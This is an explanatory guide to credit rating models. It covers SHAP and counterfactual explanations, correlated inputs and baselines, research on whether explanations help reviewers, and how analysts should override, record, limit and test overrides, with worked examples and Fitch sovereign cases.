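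Even predictions about the model itself can be wrong. A contribution of −1.9 from leverage does not necessarily mean that a little less debt would produce a slightly better rating. *Explanation Cards* warns that such intuitive readings rest on assumptions that complex models may not satisfy. A model built from decision trees, for example, might give the same rating for any leverage between 4 and 6, then a much better one at 3.9.

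Contributions also cover only the model's inputs. If the manufacturer lost its largest dealer last week, the chart has no bar for that event. It does show related inputs, such as recent sales growth, which helps the analyst avoid counting the loss twice.

Analysts also cannot detect a wrong rating by checking that the contributions add up. In the first run, they added up to exactly 6.0 although the debt figure was wrong by €3 billion. They would add up just as exactly for a badly trained model, because SHAP contributions have to sum to whatever the model produced.

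### Correlated ratios

Leverage and interest cover both depend on debt, so they are usually correlated. SHAP has to estimate what the model's output would be if only one of them were known, and there are two common ways to do that.

The *interventional* version fills in the missing ratio from any company in the reference group. It may combine the manufacturer's leverage of 5 with the interest cover of a company that has almost no debt. Few real companies look like that, so the contribution depends partly on the model's output in cases for which it had little training data. The *conditional* version fills in the missing ratio from companies that resemble the manufacturer, which is more realistic but harder to estimate.

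The choice between the interventional and conditional versions can change the explanation substantially. Suppose a model uses only leverage and lowers a company's output from 9.0 to 7.0, and interest cover is so closely tied to leverage that knowing either reveals the other. In the interventional version, leverage gets −2.0 and interest cover gets 0. In the conditional version, learning either ratio first lowers the expected output to 7.0 and learning the second changes nothing, so each ratio averages −1.0 over the two orders, even though the model doesn't use interest cover.

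*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared the two versions using a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. The researchers changed applicants' details as each version suggested. Changes based on the interventional values reduced the predicted log-odds of default much more. Interventional values therefore suit an analyst who is looking for a data error and wants to know which inputs the model used. The lower predictions do not mean that the changes would have made the applicants more likely to repay.

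When several ratios are calculated from the same figure, the analyst should also look at their combined contribution. In the last example, leverage and interest cover together contribute −2.0 in both versions. For the manufacturer, the combined debt burden contribution of −3.3 is more dependable than the split between −1.9 and −1.4, and it leads the analyst directly to the figure that was wrong.

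The unrealistic combinations create a further risk for a bank that buys a model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a dishonest developer could hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. The method works against both SHAP and LIME, another popular explanation method, which fits a simple model to the outputs around one borrower. Both test the model on inputs unlike any real borrower's, so a developer can make the model behave well on those inputs while it stays biased on real ones.

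### Choosing the baseline

Every contribution is a comparison with the reference group, so a different group produces a different explanation of the same rating. If the lender compared the manufacturer only with BB companies, the baseline would be about 6 and the contributions would add up to about zero. Leverage of 5 might be normal in that group, in which case it would contribute very little and the analyst would have less reason to check the debt.

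The most useful comparison group depends on the question. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a 20-year-old who wants a loan for tuition. The student has a short credit history compared with the average applicant, which an investor deciding whether to fund the loan may want to know, though it may be ordinary for a 20-year-old.

An analyst with a disputed rating wants to know why the model proposes BB instead of BBB+, so the natural reference group is companies the model rates BBB+. The baseline would be about 10, and the contributions would add up to the four-notch gap. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested a version of this idea that restricts the reference group to cases with particular model outputs. This method concentrated the explanation on few inputs, but the contributions changed a lot when the inputs changed slightly, and participants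 often found it confusing. Before trying this, a lender should check whether its analysts can interpret the results.

Some software offers a simpler baseline that sets every input to zero or to its average. A company with every input at zero would have no debt, profit or size. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the contributions.

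### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) applied several of them to a standard set of German loan data. Three ways of computing SHAP values produced the same ten most important inputs, although not always in the same order. LIME's top ten included only six of those inputs. An analyst using LIME might therefore start with a different input from a colleague using SHAP.

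An input's SHAP contribution can also depend on how the developers record it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of Ann, an applicant whom a model wrongly refuses. When the vendor checks whether the refusal was based on her age, the SHAP explanation changes depending on whether the data give her age as 30 or as "under 50". A bank that groups companies by size band could get a different explanation from one that uses exact sales.

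Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, studied what happens when a lender retrains its model. They trained XGBoost 100 times on data from 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUROC between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked each model's 79 inputs by total SHAP contribution over all customers.

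The top and bottom of the ranking were stable. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Ranks in the middle varied more. An input that marked whether a customer had used revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The overall agreement between the rankings was still 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so explanations for some inputs can be unstable even when overall agreement is high.

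Middle-ranking inputs probably have similar contributions, so a small change can move one of them past many others. Lin and Wang also split each month's repayment status into a separate yes-or-no input for each possible value, which may cause some of the instability. The study covers only one data set. It ranks inputs across all customers, so it does not show how much the explanation for a single customer would change.

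A lender can run a similar check on a disputed case by retraining the model several times and computing the borrower's contributions each time. The analyst can rely on a leverage contribution that stays between −2.1 and −1.7, but should not base an argument on a sector contribution that ranges from −0.6 to +0.3.

Models that use different methods can also depend on different inputs. Overes and van der Wel found some variation in the inputs their five models of government ratings relied on, although the two most accurate both relied heavily on regulatory quality and GDP per capita. Feature contributions from either model explain how that model imitates Moody's ratings, not how Moody's reached them.

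### Four analysts and a model at Tinubu

One way to judge an explanation is to compare it with what experts consider important. In *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts*, El-Qadi, Trocan and colleagues (2021) did this at Tinubu Square, a company that sells opinions on the credit risk of other companies. They trained XGBoost to predict which companies, most of them French, would go out of business within a year. Four Tinubu analysts then each divided 100 points among the model's variables according to how much each variable mattered for a company's rating.

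| Variable | Points from four analysts, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Liquidity ratio R2 | 90 |
| Solvency ratio R1 | 80 |
| Solvency ratio R2 | 55 |
| Profitability ratio R2 | 55 |
| Liquidity ratio R1 | 45 |
| Sales growth | 19 |
| Country | 19 |
| Time in business | 17 |
| Profitability ratio R1 | 15 |
| Profitability ratio R3 | 5 |

The model's most important variable by average SHAP contribution was profitability ratio R3, which measures how well a company uses its assets to produce earnings. It ranked last in the analysts' scoring, and three of the four gave it no points. The analysts put most weight on a company's ability to meet its short-term obligations, while the model relied more on profitability, time in business and country. Solvency ratio R1 was the only variable important to both.

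The analysts also disagreed with each other. One gave 30 points to profitability ratio R2 and another gave it 5, although all four worked for the same company. "The experts' view" is therefore an average of rather different opinions.

El-Qadi and colleagues did not test whether the analysts' weights predicted defaults better than the model did, so their study cannot show whether the model was wrong or the analysts had missed something. A lender could test this by turning the analysts' weights into a score and comparing its accuracy ratio with the model's on the same later years.

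The XGBoost model performed modestly. On data from 2013 to 2018 its AUROC was 0.747 (an accuracy ratio of 0.49), only slightly above logistic regression's 0.729. At the cut-off that El-Qadi and colleagues used, it identified 15 per cent of the companies that failed, and only about one in 80 of the companies it flagged failed. Its SHAP values describe which features the model used, and these may be a poor guide to what causes companies to fail.

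The two rankings also measure different things. The analysts gave general opinions, while SHAP averaged the model's behaviour over the companies in the data. Tinubu's analysts usually assess companies that ask for large amounts of credit, for which different variables may matter. If the profitability ratios are correlated, SHAP may also have attributed to one of them the effect of information that it shares with the others.

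Matching rankings would not have proved the model accurate either, because the model and the analysts could share the same mistakes. In the study, for example, both the model and Tinubu's existing scorecard give better ratings to British companies than to otherwise similar ones elsewhere. British companies may really be safer, or the data may record business failures differently in Britain. The agreement between the model and the scorecard doesn't show which explanation is right.

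Comparing an explanation with expert opinion is still a good way to find questions. If a lender's model relies mainly on a ratio that its analysts ignore, the lender should check that ratio for data errors, then ask whether the analysts should give it more attention.

### Do explanations help people find wrong outputs?

Experiments so far give little evidence that showing people SHAP values makes their decisions more accurate. The experiment closest to professional work is by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from data on loans, card payments, incomes and health. In each review, participants saw the case and the model's score, then decided whether the case was risky. In most reviews, they also saw a chart of the four largest contributions with short explanations in words.

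None of the eight versions of SHAP reliably improved accuracy compared with showing no explanation. Several made participants more confident, and three raised the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence by about 50 to 60 per cent. The version participants found clearest ignores all correlations between inputs, so the explanation people like best may be among the least realistic.

These results don't rule out a moderate benefit. For the version with the best accuracy, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. The experiment included only five professionals, too few to support strong conclusions about professionals as a group.

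In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested 288 members of the public, most with little experience of lending. Each decided on eight loan applications, and the model was right on five of them. Some participants got no help, some saw the model's prediction, and the rest saw the prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. The result for SHAP pointed towards better accuracy but did not meet the strict standard Cau and Spano set in advance. High stated confidence in a prediction made participants follow the model more often.

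Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to decide differently, also missed that standard. Cau and Spano later ran an unplanned analysis that linked counterfactuals to better accuracy. The coefficients suggest that the benefit came mainly from cases where the model was wrong, which is where a reviewer needs help. But each participant saw only three such cases, and people found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP. The finding needs a new experiment designed to test it.

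More elaborate explanations can worsen overreliance on the model. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people decide on loan applications alone and then again after seeing a model's advice. Some could look up SHAP values, counterfactuals and other explanations on a dashboard, and others could ask for them in a chat. Both groups relied on the model too much, and people whose chat used a large language model did so even more. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people feel they understood the model better than they did.

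The same concern applies to tools that turn contributions into fluent paragraphs. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed a model's predictions more often when they also saw a neutral explanation written by a language model than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive did not make people follow the predictions more often, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

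An older field experiment most closely resembles an analyst's decision to override. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), counsellors at a public employment agency saw a model's estimate of a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and could keep it or replace it with their own. One group also saw SHAP values. The researchers found evidence that the explanations let the counsellors' existing beliefs influence their assessments. A rating analyst who already distrusts shipping companies could similarly treat a negative sector contribution as proof that the distrust is justified.

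Participants in the loan and fraud experiments saw much the same information as the model, so they had little to check the explanation against. The analyst in the tractor example used an annual report to find the error. The experiments are good evidence against using contributions to persuade analysts that a rating is right, but weak evidence about using them as a list of figures to verify. A lender could test the second use by putting known errors into the data of old cases, showing the contributions to half of its analysts, and comparing how many errors each half finds.

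### Counterfactuals as evidence

For the tractor manufacturer, a counterfactual might be that with debt of €3 billion instead of €5 billion, the model rating would be BBB-. The analyst can then ask whether €2 billion of the debt might not belong in that figure. The software has to change leverage and interest cover together, because a company with €2 billion less debt would also pay less interest.

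Counterfactuals can also reveal a difference that SHAP values don't show. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions* describes a loan refusal in which SHAP gives the loan amount and the applicant's income 0.5 each. Two different decision rules would produce these values. If the lender refuses only when the amount is too high and the income too low, correcting either one reverses the refusal. If either problem is enough for a refusal, both have to be corrected. The Shapley formula averages an input's credit over the two orders in which the inputs can become known. Under the first rule, the input that becomes known second gets all the credit, and under the other rule, the one that becomes known first does. Each input therefore averages 0.5 under both rules.

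That difference determines how much it matters when an analyst doubts one of two inputs. If correcting either input would restore the established rating, a single data error could explain the whole gap. If both have to change, the analyst needs to find two errors, or one that affects both inputs, such as an error in the subsidiary's debt.

One rating can have many counterfactuals, which is their main weakness. More equity, higher sales or a different sector might each produce BBB-, and the software has to select which to show. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that explanations from DiCE, a common counterfactual tool, were much less stable than SHAP values and in some tests hardly more stable than random ones. A lender should therefore keep the software's settings fixed and limit the search to inputs that could plausibly be wrong.

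Ranges, such as "BBB- for any debt between €2.5 billion and €3 billion", may be easier to use than single values. In a house-price experiment, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that such ranges made people choose the model's estimate over their own more often, while single-value counterfactuals and importance scores did not. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. Relying on the model more helps only when the model is right, so this does not yet show that ranges help people find errors.

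### Similar past borrowers

An analyst can also compare the borrower with similar past borrowers. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes ProtoDash, a method that shows a loan officer earlier customers with similar profiles, along with their repayment records. Feature contributions and counterfactuals don't include these real outcomes.

In the version described there, the software shows the loan officer similar customers whose repayment records also resemble the model's prediction for the current one. If the model predicts trouble, the examples will mostly be people who had trouble, whether or not the prediction is right. Cau and Spano's software showed the three most similar applications with the model's predictions for them instead of the loans' actual outcomes, so the examples could not show whether the model was right. To test a model rating, the lender should choose similar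 borrowers without looking at their outcomes and then show what happened to all of them.

Even then, defaults are usually too rare to settle a dispute over a company. A group of 20 similar companies would probably have no defaults within a year whether their true PD was 2 per cent or 0.3 per cent. The final ratings those companies received after thorough reviews are more informative, although they may reflect earlier analysts' mistakes.

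Bad data can distort a search for similar companies as well as the model's rating. If the software searches for companies with leverage of 5, it will find heavily indebted ones, and the manufacturer's BB will look reasonable beside them. An analyst who instead looks for other makers of farm machinery with finance subsidiaries may notice that their input sheets leave out the subsidiaries' debt.

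## Deciding to override, confirm or correct the inputs

By this stage the analyst has an independent grade, the model rating, the established rating and the feature contributions. There are four possible outcomes. The analyst can correct the inputs and run the model again, confirm the model rating, override it, or set a provisional rating while someone looks for a missing fact. A sensible order of work is:

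1. Check the data. If an input is wrong, correct it, run the model again and start from the new model rating.
2. Date both ratings by the newest information behind them. A model rating from yesterday that rests on last December's accounts is older, for this purpose, than an agency rating from March.
3. Write down what the analyst knows that the model lacks. This should be a fact with a source, such as a court judgment.
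4. Check whether the model already uses that fact, directly or through another input.
5. Decide how many notches the fact is worth.
6. Record the reason so that someone else could check it.
7. Get approval from a person who did not propose the change.

The analyst checks the data first because a correction can resolve a disagreement over the rating without a debate about the company. An analyst who finds no new fact at steps 3 and 4 should normally confirm the model rating. The exception is when the lender uses a formula that gives some weight to the analyst's independent grade, as in the third example below.

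### The broken leg and the case for formulas

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. In his example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone sensible would abandon that estimate after the professor's doctor reports that he has just broken his leg.

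The formula has no input for broken legs because they are rare, and the researcher who built it probably had no example in the data. But nobody needs such data to make this prediction, because it follows from what everyone knows about serious injuries. Similarly, a credit model's training data may include no company that a court has ordered to pay more than two years' profit, but an analyst can still see that a company with €60 million in cash and no other source of money cannot pay €500 million by September.

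Meehl was also a leading critic of expert judgement. He and William Grove reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, in fields such as medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout draw from this research the general rule that when a formula and an expert predict human affairs from the same evidence, the formula is at least as reliable and usually more so.

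Extra information often doesn't help an analyst, although the words "from the same evidence" seem to leave room for it to do so. In one of the earliest comparisons, which Grove and Meehl describe, Sarbin (1943) tested university counsellors against an equation that predicted students' grades from their school record and an aptitude test. The counsellors also had interviews and other test results, but their predictions were no better overall. One likely reason is that people, unlike a formula, weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next.

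A broken leg differs from an interview note because its effect is large and almost certain. The argument therefore supports overriding the model for a few decisive facts, but gives little support to an analyst who merely knows more about a company. Many facts feel decisive to the person who has just discovered them. Suppose 3 of 100 disputed ratings involve a genuine broken leg. An analyst who overrides only those 3 improves 3 ratings. A colleague overrides the same 3 and 17 others, of which 7 improve and 10 get worse. The colleague has then made 10 good overrides and 10 bad ones, which cancels the benefit of spotting the real broken legs.

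It is less certain how far the research applies to credit. It mostly compares predictions with what later happened, so it bears most directly on models trained on defaults and less directly on models trained on agency grades, which learn to imitate experts. Evidence from lending is mixed. Esposito and colleagues found that analysts at the Bank of Italy improved on the bank's model, but Brown and colleagues (2012), whom Tasche cites, concluded that widespread discretion for loan officers may not make credit assessments more accurate. Tasche adds that most of the banks in that study did not have to meet the Basel requirements for internal ratings, so their controls may have been weaker.

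### A court judgment after the last accounts

A hypothetical engineering company has a model rating of BBB+ (10) and an established rating of BB (6). The model uses accounts to 31 December, which show yearly profit of €200 million and debt of €400 million. On 14 March an appeal court ordered the company to pay a competitor €500 million by 14 September. The agency cut the company's rating a week later. The lender ran its model in April, so the model rating is more recent but based on older information.

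The data are correct, because the company did not owe the money in December. But the model has no input for lawsuits, and none of its other inputs reflects the court judgment. This makes it a broken-leg case, so the analyst should override the rating downwards.

To estimate the size of the change, the analyst can add the €500 million to the company's debt and run the model again as an experiment. Leverage rises from 2 to 4.5, and the model's rating becomes BB+ (7). That is probably still too high. Most companies with leverage of 4.5 borrowed the money over several years and will repay it over several more, but this one needs €500 million in six months and has €60 million in cash and no new loan agreed. The analyst lowers the rating one more notch and records BB.

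The trial run accounts for three of the four notches, so the analyst has to decide only one. It also makes the override easier to challenge, since a colleague who disagrees can say whether they dispute the size of the liability or the deadline. The agency's BB adds little support, because the agency was reacting to the same judgment.

### A strong sector that the model already uses

A hypothetical maker of hospital equipment has a model rating of BB+ (7) and an established rating of BBB+ (10). The analyst wants to keep BBB+ because hospitals still buy equipment in a recession. But the model already includes sector as an input, which contributes +0.9 notches to this rating. Raising the rating by even one notch for the same reason would count the sector twice and make the company investment grade.

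Before confirming the model rating, the analyst should check whether the established rating depends on anything else, such as a guarantee from a parent company. Here the agency's last report is 16 months old and mentions no guarantee. The company's profit has fallen by a third since that report. The established rating is out of date, so the analyst confirms the model's rating of BB+.

The answer might be different if the analyst's information were newer than the model's. If the government announced a large increase in hospital budgets last week, a sector input based on last year's sales could not include it. The analyst might also believe that the model gives the sector too little weight. If that is true, it applies to every company in the sector, and raising only one company's rating would be unfair to the others. Under *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), a section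 of the EBA's guidelines, banks should place borrowers of similar risk in the same grade. The analyst should send the complaint to the model's developers, who can test it on the whole sector.

Fitch's ratings of governments show how hard this check can be. Fitch starts from its Sovereign Rating Model, a regression with 18 variables averaged over three years, including one forecast year. A committee then adjusts the result for factors that the model does not fully capture, a step called the Qualitative Overlay. Fitch publishes the model's result and a reason for each notch of adjustment.

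According to Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Affirms Kuwait at 'AA-'; Outlook Stable* (2026), the model rated Kuwait AA+ (16) in August 2026. The committee took off one notch for slow reform of an economy that depends heavily on oil and has a generous welfare state and a large public sector. It took off another for subsidies and wages that are hard to cut, continued deficits and rising debt. These reasons overlap because both include the cost of public employees. An analyst should therefore compare the reasons with each other as well as with the model's inputs.

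At the same review, the committee removed a third downward notch. Oil prices had earlier pushed up some of the model's variables. Once that effect reversed and the model's score fell, Fitch judged that the score fully reflected the volatility and that the extra notch was no longer justified. Fitch was right to consider whether the score already reflected this weakness, because keeping the notch would have counted it twice.

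However, Kuwait's final rating was AA- both before and after the change, because the adjustment shrank as the model's score fell. The same pattern would appear if a committee first settled on AA- and then chose the adjustments needed to reach it. One case isn't enough to tell whether that happened, but a lender can check its own records for overrides that repeatedly grow or shrink by exactly enough to keep the final rating unchanged.

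Serbia is a closer call, and more is at stake because the override keeps it below investment grade. In July 2026 the model rated Serbia BBB- (8), but Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Affirms Serbia at 'BB+'; Outlook Positive* (2026) reports that the committee took off one notch for political uncertainty and geopolitical risk. The model already includes World Bank governance indicators, which cover political stability and have the highest weight of all its variables. An analyst could reasonably argue that three-year averages miss the risk from early elections, which Serbia may hold by the end of 2026. But in its published reason, Fitch does not separate this new risk from the political weakness that the model already counts.

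### When the analyst disagrees without a decisive fact

A careful analyst sometimes reaches a different grade from the model's without knowing of any decisive fact that the model missed. Suppose the model rates a company BB (6 on a numeric scale), and an analyst who has not seen that rating gives it BBB (9). The lender knows from past reviews that the model's typical error is 1.5 notches and the analyst's is 2. Choosing one grade would discard the information in the other, so the lender can average them, giving more weight to the model's grade because its typical error is smaller.

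The standard method is inverse-variance weighting, which gives each grade a weight of one divided by the square of its typical error:

- model: 1 / 1.5² = 0.444
- analyst: 1 / 2² = 0.25

final rating = (0.444 × 6 + 0.25 × 9) / (0.444 + 0.25) = 7.1

The model gets 64 per cent of the weight and the analyst 36 per cent. The final rating is BB+ (7), one notch from the model rating instead of three. Its typical error is 1.2 notches, smaller than that of the model or the analyst alone.

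This method is consistent with the research on formulas, because the analyst supplies a judgement and a formula sets its weight. With these error sizes, the two grades would typically differ by 2.5 notches even if neither the model nor the analyst had made an unusual mistake, so a gap of three notches needs no special explanation.

The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent and that each averages zero over many borrowers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the analyst's best weight falls from 36 to 23 per cent and the average falls from 7.1 to 6.7, which still rounds to BB+. At a correlation of 0.75, the analyst's best weight is zero, and the model rating should stand at BB. The lender must also use the grade that the analyst recorded before seeing the model rating, because anchoring would make the errors correlated.

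The result also depends on how accurate the lender assumes the analyst to be. If the lender assumed a typical error of 1 notch instead of 2, the average would be 8.1, and the company would become investment grade. Analysts should not supply this figure themselves. The lender can estimate it by comparing analysts' past independent grades with the results of later, more thorough reviews.

Averaging would be a mistake for the engineering company with the court judgment. The same weights would turn a model rating of 10 and an analyst's grade of 6 into 8.6, or BBB (9), for a company that has no money to pay a debt due in September. The model's typical error of 1.5 notches describes ordinary cases, and the analyst knows this one is an exception. The lender should use the average when the model and the analyst weigh similar evidence differently, and an override when one of them lacks a decisive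 fact.

### A provisional rating while facts are missing

An analyst may know which fact would settle a dispute but not yet be able to establish it. Suppose the model rates a company BBB (9) and the established rating is BB+ (7). The company says it repaid a €200 million loan in June, which would explain the difference, but the lending bank will take two weeks to confirm this. If the analyst had to decide now, they would be guessing about something they will soon know.

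A provisional rating needs a written record of the grade to use in the meantime, the question to answer, the person responsible and the deadline. Here the lender would probably keep BB+, because two weeks of unnecessary caution would do little harm. If the bank confirms the repayment, the analyst confirms BBB. If the loan is still outstanding, the analyst corrects the debt figure and runs the model again.

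Waiting makes sense only if the answer could change a decision. If the lender offers the same terms to BBB and BBB- companies, it should not spend two weeks finding out which of the two ratings a borrower deserves. A provisional rating may also become permanent because everyone has moved on to other work. The lender can prevent this by automatically sending the case to a committee on the day the deadline passes.

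Rating agencies use similar flags. In September 2025, Fitch changed its method for rating governments' debts and marked 435 debt instruments from 25 governments as under observation (Hanif, 2025, *Fitch put Pakistan's debt ratings under review*). The ratings did not change at once, but Fitch used the flag to tell investors that the ratings might change during a six-month reassessment. A lender that leaves the old grade in place should flag it in the same way, so that a loan officer does not approve a ten-year loan based on a rating that may change next week.

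### Writing down the reason

Banks have a legal duty to document overrides, but a record can satisfy an auditor and still be useless to the next analyst. Here is a poor reason for lowering the engineering company's rating from BBB+ to BB:

> Serious legal problems and a weaker outlook. The agency also rates the company BB.

A better reason for the same override would be:

> This override reflects an event after the date of the accounts. On 14 March the appeal court ordered the company to pay €500 million by 14 September. The model used accounts to 31 December, which include nothing for this case. Adding the €500 million to debt in a trial run gives BB+. The override goes one notch lower, to BB, because the company has €60 million in cash and has not agreed a loan. The rating is due for review on 14 September, or earlier if the company raises the money. The sources are the judgment and the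 company's statement of 15 March.

Both notes lead to the same grade. With the second, a colleague can look up the judgment, repeat the trial run and dispute the last notch. A year later, the lender can check whether the analyst was right about the cash. The first note contains nothing that could turn out to be false. "Weaker outlook" would fit almost any downgrade, and the agency's rating is what the lender was trying to assess.

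The opening words, "event after the accounts", are a reason code from a fixed list. A short list is usually enough:

- event after the accounts;
- support from a parent company or government;
- important fact for which the model has no input;
- known weakness of the model;
- average of the model rating and an independent grade.

Input corrections need a separate list of reason codes. Most lists also need an "other" code. If analysts use it often, the lender should read the notes they enter with it and add the missing reasons to the list.

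The review date matters because an override can stay in place after it is no longer needed. Suppose the engineering company takes out a ten-year loan of €500 million to pay the judgment. The next accounts will include the loan, and the model will lower the company's rating. If the four-notch override is still in place, the lawsuit will have lowered the final rating twice. The lender should require a new decision whenever new accounts arrive, like the one Fitch's committee made when Kuwait's score fell.

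Analysts should record confirmations too. Fitch Ratings' (2022) table for Finland lists the model's AA+, a zero for each of four kinds of adjustment (structural features, the economy, public finances and external finances) and a final rating of AA+. Each zero shows that the committee made no adjustment of that kind, whereas a blank could mean that nobody had looked. Confirming the model's result can also change the published rating. The Portugal Brief's *Fitch Lifts Portugal to A+* (2026) reports that when Fitch upgraded Portugal from A to A+ in September 2026, its model produced the higher score and the committee made no adjustment.

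### Approval and limits on overrides

The person who approves an override should be able to reject it. Fitch Ratings' *The Rating Process* (2025) describes a primary analyst who makes a recommendation for US public borrowers, and it requires analysts and committee members to consider the factors in the published criteria. A lender can copy this with two people. The first proposes the override, and the second reads the sources and independently decides whether the fact is really missing from the model (step 3) and whether it matters as much as the first person claims (step 4). An approver who only checks that the form is complete adds no information about whether the override is justified.

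Many lenders also limit which overrides an analyst may make. Tasche lists three such limits, which allow only downgrades, only changes above a minimum size, or no changes to the best grades. Others set a maximum size or require senior approval for upgrades. They would have quite different effects on the two invented companies whose ratings changed:

| Limit | Court judgment, from 10 to 6 | Weighted average, from 6 to 7 |
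|---|---|---|
| Downgrades only | Allowed | Blocked |
| At least two notches | Allowed | Blocked |
| At most three notches | Stops at 7 | Allowed |
| None if the model rating is A- (11) or better | Allowed | Allowed |
| Senior approval for upgrades | Ordinary approval | Senior approval |

A downgrades-only rule makes the lender's ratings more cautious. It also prevents a misuse that worries Tasche, in which a bank uses overrides to hide how risky its borrowers are. But the lender can never correct a model that is too harsh on a particular company. The rule also removes a warning sign that the model's PDs may be too low. Tasche suggests checking for this when most overrides are downgrades, but under this rule all of them are, even if the PDs are accurate.

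The reason for setting a minimum size for overrides is that people often cannot tell neighbouring grades apart, but one notch can matter a great deal. Under a two-notch minimum, Fitch's committee could not have made its one-notch adjustment to Serbia, and the country would have been rated investment grade. A minimum also encourages analysts to exaggerate, because one who thinks a rating should move one notch has to argue for two.

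A limit on the size of an override keeps one person's opinion from replacing the model. *Fitch Rating*, an undated guide from the United Nations Development Programme, says that Fitch's committee can move a government's rating by up to two notches in each category and three overall. Anyone relying on these figures should check them against Fitch's current sovereign criteria, issued on 27 April 2026. For US local governments, Fitch Ratings (2025) confirms a cap of three notches in either direction. Fitch rated New York City's basic measures AA-, with a score of 7.56, and added one notch for economic and institutional strength, which raised the score to 8.56, in the middle of the AA range.

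Fitch calls that adjusted AA the "Model Implied Rating". A lender that used the term the same way would have no override to record, because the adjustment happens before the model rating exists. It should also store the unadjusted score, or it will not be able to check later whether the adjustments helped.

A limit on the size of overrides can prevent an analyst from assigning the right rating. In the court judgment case, a three-notch limit would leave the engineering company at BB+, although the analyst has good evidence for BB. Large overrides are suspicious when the reason is vague, but a rare, decisive fact that the model missed can easily justify a change of four notches or more. A lender could let an analyst change a rating by up to three notches and send anything larger to a committee. It would then examine unusual cases more closely without ruling out the right answer. Under the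 EBA's guidelines, an IRB bank in the EU should apply any limit only to upgrades.

Forbidding overrides in the best grades makes sense for small disagreements. The PDs for AA+ and AA are so close that an analyst's time is better spent elsewhere. But the rule depends on the model rating, which may itself be wrong. If the engineering company had started at A- instead of BBB+, the rule would have kept it at A- after the court judgment. A better rule would block an override only when both the model rating and the analyst's grade are in the top group.

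Requiring senior approval for upgrades is a milder guard against generosity, because well-supported upgrades can still go through. It takes managers' time, and some analysts will avoid the extra work by confirming a rating they think is too low. The weighted average above moves a company from BB to BB+, and that upgrade would need a senior signature even though it may not change the company's loan. A lender can reduce the extra work by requiring senior approval only when an upgrade moves a company to investment grade, lowers the lender's required capital by a set amount, or concerns one of the lender's largest loans.

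## Testing whether overrides improve ratings

A lender that keeps both the model rating and the final rating of every borrower can check whether its analysts' overrides helped. Once it knows which borrowers defaulted, it calculates the accuracy ratio for both sets of ratings. Tasche proposes this comparison as a first criterion for judging overrides. The final ratings should separate defaulters from survivors at least as well as the model ratings do.

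### Comparing the two sets of ratings

Suppose a lender rated 1,000 companies a year ago and 20 have since defaulted. Its analysts overrode 50 of the ratings, lowering 30 companies from BB to B and raising 20 from B to BB. Three of the lowered companies and one of the raised companies defaulted.

| Grade | Model rating: survivors | Model rating: defaulters | Final rating: survivors | Final rating: defaulters |
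|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 500 | 4 | 500 | 4 |
| BB | 300 | 6 | 292 | 4 |
| B | 180 | 10 | 188 | 12 |

The 20 defaulters and 980 survivors form 19,600 pairs. Under the model ratings, the defaulter has the worse grade in 11,000 pairs and the better grade in 3,000, which gives an accuracy ratio of 8,000 / 19,600, or 0.41. Under the final ratings the figures are 11,504 and 2,672, and the accuracy ratio is 0.45.

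The lender can then measure the effect of downgrades and upgrades separately. With only the downgrades, the accuracy ratio would have been 0.46, and with only the upgrades, it would have been 0.40, so the upgrades seem to have slightly reduced accuracy. But that conclusion depends on the one upgraded company that defaulted. If it had survived, the upgrades would have raised the accuracy ratio by almost two points.

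The lender can test overrides by reason code or by analyst in the same way. It starts from the model ratings, applies one group of overrides and recalculates the accuracy ratio. It should keep all 1,000 companies in each calculation. The 30 downgraded companies all shared one grade before the override and another after it, so testing them alone would give an accuracy ratio of zero both times.

This test should use the rating the model produced after any input corrections. Otherwise, the benefit of correcting a typing error would be counted as a benefit of overrides. A lender that also stores the rating from the uncorrected data can measure separately how much the data checks contributed.

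The length of the test should match the reason for the override. For example, if an analyst lowers a rating because a large bond falls due in three years, one year of default data can't show whether the analyst was right.

### Too few defaults

In an example from Tasche, an expert upgrades a borrower with a poor model rating, and the borrower defaults within twelve months. The default may just be bad luck, even though it looks like clear evidence that the override was unjustified. Only a significant number of such cases would point to a bias.

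If analysts override 200 ratings and the borrowers each have a PD of 2 per cent, the lender should expect 4 defaults. Even if the PD is exactly right and the defaults are independent, the actual number will be from 1 to 8 in about 96 per cent of years. Defaults cluster in recessions, which makes the true range wider.

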